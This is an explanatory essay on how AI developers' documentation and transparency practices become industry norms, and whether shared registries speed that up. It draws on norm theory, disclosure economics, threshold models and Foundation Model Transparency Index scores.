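# How documentation and transparency norms form among AI developers, and what shared registries add

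## What AI developers document, and when a practice counts as a norm

AI documentation consists of the records developers publish about the data they collect, the models they train and the risks they test for. Researchers proposed the first general forms for it in 2018, and companies have since added longer and more specialised ones. Much of this publishing is voluntary. Companies differ in how much they disclose, and some have dropped practices they once followed. How does a practice that a few companies choose become one that nearly all of them feel bound to follow? And does a shared registry, a common, maintained list with the same fields for every entry, make that happen sooner?

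The newer documents mostly concern foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models, though some laws define the term by training compute and revenue.

### From datasheets to transparency reports

The datasheet for a dataset came first. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply even a capacitor with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators write its datasheet by answering seven groups of questions, from why they made the dataset to who will maintain it. They write mainly for people deciding whether to train or test a model on the data. One example covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of face photographs created for the single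 task of telling whether two pictures show the same person. Someone who wants to build an age estimator from the photographs can learn from the datasheet that they were collected for another purpose, and can check what it says about subpopulations before relying on the data.

Gebru and colleagues tried their documentation questions on product teams at two large US technology firms, and found that teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. They therefore spread those questions over the stages of the work. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. They observed the avoidance while working alongside a few teams and did not measure it, but it suggests that the layout of a form affects what companies will put in it.

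A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked developers to write one or two pages under nine headings. The intended readers included engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers and people affected by a model's outputs. Their central request was that developers break test results down by group. In their sample card for a smile detector, the share of faces wrongly labelled as smiling, out of all those labelled as smiling, was much higher for older men than for any other group. A reader of that card could sensibly use the detector to pick out fun moments in a photo album but avoid using it on a varied public.

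Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports another concern, that the format may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people the models affect. Both proposals have spread nonetheless. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) puts each at more than 2,000 citations and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. Citation counts measure how often scholars mention an idea, but not how many companies act on it.

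System cards are much longer. A frontier developer publishes one with a release, covering capability tests, risk tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Customers can use a system card to judge whether a model suits them, and outside researchers can look for weak tests or changes since the last release. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* does the latter, working through more than 200 pages. It uses "model card" and "system card" for the same document, which makes it hard to count either. A card can also change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers an earlier pair of models, and two days later the company added a list of corrections, including one to a wrong setting in the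 account of a benchmark result.

A safety framework is a standing document that sets out how a developer will judge and handle severe risks from its models, whereas a system card reports on one release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. An early example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. Regulators and researchers are the natural readers, since they can compare a framework with the next system card to check whether the company ran the tests it had promised.

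Finally, in a transparency report, a developer describes its practices by answering a fixed list of questions, which may come from a law or from outside researchers. Companies have prepared such reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Because the questions are fixed, readers can compare two companies on the same point. Many useful publications don't allow this. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report, which describes misuse the company disrupted, such as a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and security teams can act on that information, but Anthropic chooses the cases, so nobody can compare its record with a rival's. Allison-Hope and Wallace want standard topics, uniform methods and a regular schedule.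 They have a stake in this, as Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They also point out that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers need different facts, and that no single report will satisfy them all.

### What a norm is

A norm is a practice that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. This definition is based on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), which sets two conditions: I expect enough others to follow the practice (an empirical expectation), and I believe enough others think I should (a normative expectation). People who hold both expectations prefer to conform, and they lose that preference if the expectations lapse. "Enough" can be fewer than everyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia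 of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) adds that people differ in how many others they consider enough and how many they believe comply.

Both conditions matter because following a norm usually requires some sacrifice. Datasheets take staff time, as Gebru and colleagues admit, and may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Suppose each of two developers would gain most if only the other published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Bicchieri claims that a norm turns it into a different game. The table applies her ranking of outcomes to this case.

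| What the developers do | Outcome without a norm | Outcome with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both publish | Second best for each | Best for each |
| One publishes, the other withholds | Worst for the publisher, best for the withholder | Worst for the publisher, third best for the withholder |
| Both withhold | Third best for each | Second best for each |

Without the norm, a developer does better to withhold whatever the other company does. With the norm, it does best to match the other company, so both publishing and both withholding are stable outcomes. If a company stops believing that its rivals will publish, it is back in the original game and does better to withhold. This may partly explain why disclosure practices sometimes reverse, but it assumes that companies benefit from withholding when there is no norm, which conflicts with some theories of disclosure.

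Habits, unlike norms, do not depend on other people. Bicchieri's example is brushing her teeth, which she would do whether or not anyone else did. A team that documents its models so its own engineers can find things later has a habit, because it would continue even if every competitor stopped.

A technical standard specifies what a conforming document or product looks like. Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), for example, a model card "MUST" carry an open licence and "SHOULD" cover intended uses, evaluation and risks. Anyone can write such a standard, and it may go unused. Some standards become conventions, which people follow in order to fit in with each other. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes conventions from norms by who is harmed when someone breaks them. A developer that saves its model cards in a format no one else's software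 can read mostly harms itself, while one that withholds test results harms other people.

The state sets legal duties, specifying who must do what and attaching formal penalties. Norms are vaguer, and their penalties are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism. When a legal duty and a norm cover the same practice, it is hard to tell which one a company is responding to.

### Three tests

Researchers cannot observe a company's expectations directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Three signs are practical to look for: most developers follow the practice, breaches draw complaints, and developers that breach it explain why or correct the omission.

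Compliance is the easiest sign of a norm to count, but it is the weakest evidence on its own because habit or law could also produce it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a study of norms among states, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) separate the existence of a norm from behaviour so that they can ask whether the norm changes behaviour. They look instead for disapproval and justifications. For example, the United States felt compelled to explain why it still used land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Compliance still belongs among the tests because developers form their expectations of one another largely by watching what the others do.

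An objection from a developer's own staff, a large customer or a rival is probably better evidence of a norm than one from a commentator who objects to everything, because Bicchieri's second condition concerns the people whose opinion the developer cares about. A practice without exceptions may produce no complaints at all, since there has to be a breach before anyone can complain about it.

A developer's excuse for not having published a report can show whether it accepts that publishing is a norm. A developer that promises the report within two weeks accepts the norm, while one that says "nobody else does it" disputes that the norm exists. Bicchieri notes that the second excuse is a reasonable defence for ignoring a social norm, though not a moral one.

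To test compliance with a practice such as "publish a system card with each frontier release", a researcher would list every frontier release in a period and record whether a card came out the same day, later or never. Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners while selling Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to the newsletter item *Behold Mythos!*, and it wrote one system card for both. The researcher would have to decide whether a release to partners alone requires a card, and whether a two-page model card counts as one. For releases that came without a card, the researcher would next look at who objected, whether they treated the absence as a lapse by that company, and what the company itself said. A company that calls the release an experiment or a preview is offering a kind of excuse, because it is in effect claiming that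 the rule does not apply yet.

"Disclose training data" is harder to test, partly because the phrase could mean naming the sources, describing what the data contain or releasing the data themselves. The original model card template also allowed an exemption. Under "Training Data", Mitchell and colleagues noted that this "may not be possible to provide in practice", and their sample card for a toxic-comment detector has the word "Proprietary" there, followed by a brief description. A developer that writes a sentence or two can therefore say that it has followed the template. A researcher looking for complaints would need to find reproach. *Behold Mythos!* lists training data among the things that Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5, but a line in a fact box is not necessarily an objection. The researcher would also want to know whether developers give reasons for not disclosing,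 such as competition or lawsuits, because feeling no need to give one counts against a norm.

### Shared registries and the question of speed

Shared registries differ in who runs them, whether entry is compulsory, whether the public can read them, and whether anyone checks the entries. In medicine, *Heterogeneity of primary outcome measures used in clinical trials*, a survey of trials in eye disease, sets out what an international committee of medical journal editors requires of a trial registry. A not-for-profit body must run it, the public must have free access, some mechanism must ensure that the data are valid, and each entry must have at least 20 set items. The editors did not make registration a legal duty, but from 2005 their journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials.

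An index also has fixed fields, but its purpose is to give scores, which outside researchers assign. A leaderboard ranks models by performance and may not cover documentation. An archive stores documents as their authors issued them. For example, one website that collects system cards has a copy of Anthropic's from June 2026. An archive cannot easily show that a card is missing, because a card that nobody wrote leaves no file. A registry that lists every frontier release, with a field for the system card, would show a blank where a card was missing.

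Such blanks in a registry could strengthen or weaken a norm. If most fields are filled in, a developer learns that its rivals do publish and that its own omission stands out. If most are empty, it learns that hardly any of them publish, which on Bicchieri's account should weaken its wish to conform.

Whether a registry speeds up a norm depends on what it is compared with. The simplest comparison is with the same documents scattered across company websites. Another is with an index that isn't a registry but also makes gaps visible. A third is with a penalty alone. In medicine, *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) credits the editors' rule with a major effect on registration because researchers feared losing publication in influential journals. But *The ICMJE and URM* recounts that a suitable registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, already existed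 when the editors announced that rule in September 2004. Changes after the announcement are therefore evidence more about the penalty than about the registry.

Speed can be measured as the number of years between the first document of a kind and the point when, say, three quarters of frontier developers publish one. It can also be measured as the delay between a model's release and its system card, or between a complaint and the repair. The best available way to isolate the registry's effect is probably to track the same developers before and after it opens, comparing practices that have a field in the registry with practices that don't. If disclosure rises equally for both, something other than the registry is likely responsible.

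Even then, it would be hard to isolate a registry's effect. Developers that join a voluntary registry may be the ones that already disclose most. There are also few frontier developers, and in a group of ten, one company changing its mind moves the compliance rate by ten percentage points. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm often spreads widely once a critical mass of actors has accepted it, so a registry that opened shortly before that point would seem to have caused a rise that was coming anyway.

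## Theories of why companies disclose, and laboratory tests of them

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains by withholding information. Economists who modelled product quality around 1980 reached nearly the opposite conclusion: customers take silence as a sign of poor quality, so companies disclose out of self-interest, even without a norm. Sociologists and political scientists have focused more on a company's peers than on its customers, and ask how many companies must adopt a practice before the next one follows. A registry could influence disclosure through either customers or peers.

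### Unraveling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. Only the seller knows the number. The seller may not lie, but may say "at least six" or say nothing. A seller with seven apples who says "at least six" loses money, since "at least seven" would fetch a higher price. Buyers who work this out take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and an unlabelled box to be empty. The seller then does best to state the true number. This result, in which every company discloses because buyers take silence as bad news, is called unraveling.

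Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product. Because the buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavourable, the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant. Where this holds, a law against lying is enough to bring about disclosure without a law requiring it.

For example, suppose each AI developer has a safety quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Readers rate a developer at its true quality if it publishes, and at the average quality of all silent developers if it doesn't. If everybody is silent, that average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent developers now range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average then drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and eventually only a developer at 0 has no reason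 to publish.

Now let publishing cost something, in staff time or legal risk. Call the cost *c*, and call the quality below which developers stay silent *t*. The silent developers average *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If publishing costs 10, the cutoff is 20, because a developer at 20 gets 10 either way: it nets 10 after paying to publish, and readers would value it at 10 if it said nothing. The developers below the cutoff, one in five, stay silent.

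Some readers may not draw the inference at all. Let a share *n* of them assume that a silent developer is simply average, at 50, while the rest still reason correctly. The value of silence is now a mixture of the two beliefs:

*t* − *c* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*/2

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *t*(1 + *n*)/2 = *c* + 50*n*, and therefore

*t* = 2(*c* + 50*n*)/(1 + *n*)

| Cost of publishing | Share of readers who take silence as average | Developers below this quality stay silent |
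|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 10 | none | 20 |
| 0 | one half | 33 |
| 10 | one half | 47 |
| 5 | one half | 40 |
| 10 | one fifth | 33 |
| 5 | one fifth | 25 |

A registry could change either quantity in the formula. A ready-made form might reduce the cost of disclosing, *c*, and showing empty fields beside completed ones might reduce the share of unsuspecting readers, *n*. If the cost fell from 10 to 5 and the share of unsuspecting readers fell from one half to one fifth, the cutoff would fall from about 47 to 25. The change in readers has the larger effect, since it would lower the cutoff to 33 on its own, while halving the cost alone would lower it only to 40. Even if disclosure cost nothing, a third of developers would stay silent as long as half the readers were unsuspecting.

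The quarter of companies that stay silent are the least safe, and they are the ones readers would most like to hear from. Disapproval could get them to publish. Losing goodwill for staying silent has the same effect in the equation as a cut in the cost of publishing, so the loss needed to make everyone publish is *c* + 50*n*, which is 35 points before the registry and 15 after it. On these figures, getting everyone to publish still takes a norm once there is a registry, but the norm can be much weaker.

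### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

The share of unsuspecting readers matters a good deal, and economists have tried to study such readers in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of people played a disclosure game. The sender saw a secret whole number from one to five and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would reveal every number above one, and receivers would guess one when the sender said nothing. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would instead guess three, the average of all five numbers.

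Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so disclosure unravelled only partly. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected receivers to be more credulous withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers did trust silence too much, at least without repeated feedback, so hiding low numbers was a sensible response.

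In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell receivers the true number after each round, so they can learn what kinds of numbers senders tend to withhold. A registry does not provide this feedback, because it shows that a field is blank but not the missing information. Readers would learn only if the facts came out later, through an incident or an outside test, and somebody connected them to the earlier omission. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, advises policymakers to "help customers to understand the sound of silence", which probably takes more than a list of what developers have and have not disclosed.

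It is also unclear how well these players represent readers of AI documentation. Some of those readers are professionals who look for missing tests as part of their job, and they may be far more suspicious than people guessing numbers for small sums. Ordinary customers may be less suspicious than the players, since many will never notice that a document is missing. The experiment is good evidence that unraveling can fail even when disclosure is free and lying is impossible, but we can't use it to estimate *n* for AI.

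### Thresholds

The theories so far assume that each developer cares only about its readers. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered people whose decisions depend on how many others act. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

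The model applies to any yes-or-no choice whose pros and cons depend on how many others make it. Publishing safety tests is plausibly such a choice, because the first company to publish exposes itself to comparisons that its rivals avoid. Among ten developers with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the one with threshold 0 publishes. Nobody has a threshold of 1, so adoption stops at one developer.

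Suppose a law then obliges only the most reluctant developer, the one with threshold 9, to publish.

| Step | Who starts publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer with threshold 0, and by law the one with threshold 9 | 2 |
| 1 | Both developers with threshold 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Those with thresholds 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Those with thresholds 5 and 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Those with thresholds 7 and 8 | 10 |

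The law binds only one company, but all ten end up publishing. They would keep publishing even if the law later lapsed, because the developer with threshold 9 now sees nine others publishing and would continue by choice.

In Granovetter's simple version, nobody leaves once they have joined. If developers also stop when too few others publish, one developer's exit can lead the rest to stop. Suppose all ten publish and then the pioneer, with threshold 0, stops. Each remaining developer now sees eight others publishing, so the one with threshold 9 stops. The rest then see seven, so the one with threshold 8 stops, and this continues until nobody publishes. A practice that every developer follows could therefore be quite fragile if it depends on one company that would have published even if no others did.

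A researcher therefore can't infer developers' attitudes from their behaviour. When adoption is stuck at one company, the other nine look like opponents, but two of them would publish if just one more company did. The average threshold is also a poor guide to adoption, since it is 4.6 in the stuck group and 4.5 in a group with thresholds from 0 to 9, where everyone ends up publishing. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group with a strong shared interest in acting that waits in frustration for someone to start, while a group with much weaker interest mobilises completely.

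In this model, a registry lets developers count correctly how many others have published. In the example with the law, two developers publish at the start. If their documents are hard to find and the companies with threshold 2 have noticed only one of the two developers, adoption stops there. An accurate public list would restart it. However, nobody can observe a company's threshold before it acts, and afterwards almost any order of adoption fits some set of thresholds, so the model is more useful for showing possible outcomes than for forecasting.

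### Tipping points in the laboratory

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who kept using a different name whatever their partners did.

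Each of the five trials compared a group whose minority was below 25% with one whose minority was at or slightly above 25%. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. In all five groups with larger minorities (25% to 31%), most participants switched. In one trial, adding a single confederate turned failure into success. The result contradicts earlier models in which 10% was enough, and is closer to the 30% suggested by some studies of women in corporate leadership.

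The experiment does not show that two or three of ten frontier developers, roughly a quarter, would be enough to establish a disclosure norm. Centola and colleagues say themselves that 25% is not a universal value. The game also differs from disclosure in ways that probably made change easier. Players lose nothing by adopting a new name for a face once their partners use it, whereas publishing bad test results hurts a developer even if every rival does the same. In the terms used earlier, the experiment changed a convention, and a norm that requires some sacrifice may need a larger minority or firmer penalties. The confederates also had no commercial reason to give up, while few companies would accept a disadvantage indefinitely if their rivals ignored them.

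The experiment also did not test a public list. Participants saw only their own partner's choice and did not know how large the group was. In the accompanying model, the minority needs to be larger when people base their choices on a longer memory of past encounters. A registry that kept years of blank entries visible could therefore conceivably make an established habit of nondisclosure harder to change.

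In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) ran a large test of a threshold model. Participants' preferences shifted gradually, so they had to weigh what they wanted against the pressure to conform. The trio's VoxEU article, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, points out that a norm may lag behind the attitudes of the people who follow it, which could justify outside intervention. Developers might similarly keep withholding information after most of them would prefer that everyone published it.

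### How norms spread among states and organisations

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms with three stages. A norm emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt it. After a tipping point the norm cascades, as other states adopt it to be seen as legitimate, to fit in and to think well of themselves. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than eighty years to spread to its first twenty states, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, but some forty-eight more states adopted it in the next twenty years.

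In the cases Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, norms rarely reached a tipping point before a third of states had adopted them. About a third of states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and by December the treaty had 124 adherents. But Finnemore and Sikkink concede that researchers have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will, and many norms never do. A threshold that researchers identify after a norm has spread is weak evidence about the next campaign.

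A norm's success also depends on whether "critical" states adopt it, meaning those without which it would fail in its purpose, such as countries that make land mines in the case of a land mine ban. Similarly, a disclosure norm that covers many small developers but misses the companies with the most capable models would achieve little. Unanimity isn't necessary, since the land mine ban spread without the United States. The political scientist Petrova argues from the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions that a norm can even spread because great powers oppose it. If that applies to companies, a leading developer's public refusal might energise the campaign for disclosure, though it could just as easily give other developers an excuse to refuse.

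Finnemore and Sikkink give two reasons to expect a registry to help. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and writing a norm into an organisation's rules makes it clear what counts as a violation and who should respond. But they do not consider such rules essential, since women's suffrage spread similarly in Latin America, where a regional body promoted it, and in places without such a body. They also warn that an organisation's other aims shape the norms it promotes. A registry run by an industry group might have different fields from one run by safety researchers.

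Companies can also become alike without sharing any norm. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are uncertain what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared standards from one employer to the next.

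All three could produce system cards. A large customer might demand one, a new company might copy a rival's because nobody knows what a good one looks like, and safety researchers who change jobs might expect their new employer to publish them as the old one did. Only some of this behavior would be following a norm, since a company that copies its rival's template out of uncertainty may expect no disapproval if it stops.

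### How a registry could speed or slow a norm

These theories suggest four ways in which a registry could speed a norm up:

- A common form settles what counts as compliance and makes selective reporting harder. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only some of the facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones. A developer with twenty test results, and readers with patience for five, will show its best five unless the form names the five in advance.
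- Visible gaps prompt readers to ask why a company is silent, which lowers the share who assume it is average. Critics also save the effort of finding out what is missing.
- Common knowledge of who complies lets developers rely on each other. If all of them consult the same list, each knows how many publish and also knows that its rivals know. A company that would publish only alongside others needs that assurance, and a private survey with the same figures could not give it.
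- Lower cost brings in developers that were close to publishing already. A company might fill in one form in place of several questionnaires, and a newcomer could follow earlier entries.

There are also at least three ways in which a registry could slow one down:

- A low minimum can become the ceiling. To attract members, a registry may ask for little, such as a link to any safety document. If critics then treat a full entry as good behaviour, a developer that used to publish more has less reason to continue.
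- Visible non-participation can put off companies that had overestimated their rivals. A developer that needs five others, and believes that six publish, loses its reason to follow once a registry shows only three.
- Box-ticking can replace the practice that the entry is supposed to describe. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, discusses how organisations separate their formal structure from their actual work. A developer could keep a complete entry about risk testing that has no influence on what it releases.

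Since an accurate list can push developers either way, the timing of a registry probably matters. After it opens, a practice should spread faster if it is more common than developers believed, and stall if it is rarer. Researchers could test this by asking developers to estimate compliance before the registry opens. Whether developers treat the requirements as a ceiling or merely tick boxes depends more on how the registry is run, particularly on whether its requirements rise over time and whether anyone checks the entries.

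### Assumptions that fail for AI developers

Unraveling requires statements that buyers can check. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman notes that a doctor's boast of being the best at treating ulcers is easy to make and hard to verify. AI documents contain both kinds of statement. Outsiders can confirm that a system card exists and can often rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they usually can't check a description of training data or of security inside the company. A careless developer can write the same reassuring paragraph as a careful one, so readers discount it, and the careful developer gains less from writing it. For qualities that are hard to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could offer to pay for certain failures of its model, but no company could credibly insure the public against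 a catastrophe.

Readers must also be able to tell whether a developer has anything to disclose. Milgrom points out that the full result depends on the buyer being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses what happens when readers do not know what the sender knows, and finds that unraveling breaks down. Return to the example with no cost and fully suspicious readers, but suppose that one developer in five never ran the safety test and nobody can tell which. A silent developer might now be untested, with an average quality of 50, or might be hiding a poor result. The cutoff satisfies

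*t* = [0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [0.2 + 0.8 × (*t*/100)]

which gives a *t* of about 31. Nearly a third of the developers that did run the test would hide the result behind those that did not. A registry field asking whether the developer ran the test would help, provided that someone could catch a false "no".

Disclosure may also hurt the best developers most, because their methods are the ones most worth copying. Suppose that publishing gives rivals secrets worth 60% of a developer's quality. If nobody publishes, readers value every silent developer at 50, and even a perfect one would net only 40 by going first. No developer then gains by publishing first, even though every reader reasons correctly. Fields that reveal results without methods would avoid some of this harm, but a reader often needs the method to judge the result.

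Customers may not care enough about safety for silence to hurt a developer's business, particularly where the harm would fall on other people. If customers give safety only a quarter of the weight assumed above, a publishing cost of 10 keeps every developer scoring below 80 silent, rather than only those below 20. Pressure to disclose would then have to come from regulators, staff or the public, who have less direct control over a company's revenue.

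Finally, unraveling assumes that readers agree on what counts as good news. A report that a model can find serious flaws in software may attract security firms but alarm a regulator. If a developer stays silent, neither audience can be sure which of them it is trying to avoid.

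## Scores over time: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and other ratings

To find out whether disclosure is spreading, researchers need to measure the same companies repeatedly. One of the few attempts is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group based mainly at Stanford University has published three times since October 2023. The average score rose from 37 points out of 100 to 58, then fell to 41. The researchers changed the questions, the companies and the way they gathered information between editions, so the averages don't by themselves show that a norm started to form and then collapsed.

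### How the index works

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), divided transparency into 100 indicators. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The indicators fall into three domains. "Upstream" covers what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing power. "Model" covers its properties, capabilities and risks, and "downstream" covers its distribution, the rules for using it and its effects on society. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

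The researchers pick prominent developers of different types and from different regions, and score each on one flagship model. In 2023 they searched the internet for information the companies had published. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead asked companies to answer the questions themselves, in transparency reports that could include unpublished information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched those sources.

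Two researchers then score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies see their provisional scores and may dispute them or disclose more. That year, companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points from the first draft to the final version. A company that puts more work into its reply can therefore expect a better score.

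For example, a developer meets the indicator for computing hardware by disclosing both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to build the model. In 2024 Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which covers both. For its 2025 model, Meta named the chip (the H100) and gave a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but did not say how many chips it had used. This answer is quite informative, but it earned no point because it does not meet the definition and the index has no half points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells mainly to businesses, also became vaguer. It went from exact counts of 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips to "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40. Its score on the indicator did not change, because approximate amounts count.

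### The three editions

| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, for a joint model) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The latest results listed on the index's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), are from December 2025.

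Roughly two thirds of the 21-point increase in 2024 came from information that developers first made public in their reports. These disclosures covered an average of 16.6 indicators per developer and added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75, while OpenAI gained one point. AI21 Labs also published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. AI21 Labs and Writer, another company that sells to businesses, disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from training their models.

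Some of the gains mean less than they seem to. Companies' share of the available points on data labour, the human work that goes into creating training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they used no outside workers. Among companies that didn't say this, the share was 36%. The share of points for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to legal risk, since companies may be liable if their data contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

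### Who disclosed most in 2025

The table below groups the 13 companies in the 2025 edition in four ways. The averages come from the final scores that Wan and colleagues published. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI safety whose members include several of the largest developers.

| Grouping | Group | Companies | Average score |
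|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | Mainly businesses | 4 | 68 |
| | Businesses and consumers | 7 | 30 |
| | Mainly consumers | 2 | 23 |
| Flagship model | Open-weight | 5 | 50 |
| | Closed | 8 | 35 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | 5 | 38 |
| | Non-members | 8 | 42 |
| Author of the report | The company | 7 | 54 |
| | The researchers | 6 | 25 |

With so few companies, one or two can create a pattern. Open-weight developers score higher on average than closed ones only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which average about 81. The other three open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) average 30, below the average for closed developers. So a company can let anyone download its model and still disclose little about how it built the model.

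The difference by business model is larger, and the three highest scorers (IBM at 95, Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66) all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. This fits the theory of unraveling, which depends on buyers noticing when a seller withholds information. A scoring rule introduced in 2025 may also have helped these companies, because it gives a developer a point for stating that it lacks certain information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer said that they lacked usage information from the companies deploying their models. Writer received full marks for usage data, although no company that year published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

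The five members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored between 31 and 46, while non-members ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They think large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI are especially similar, with the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied. Companies that copy and hire from each other could end up this alike without any norm, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts.

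Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. They could reveal facts that the researchers could not find, but they may also have been more open to begin with. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as code or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied an average of 4.6 of these, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is much narrower than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that a good part of the overall difference comes from who wrote the report.

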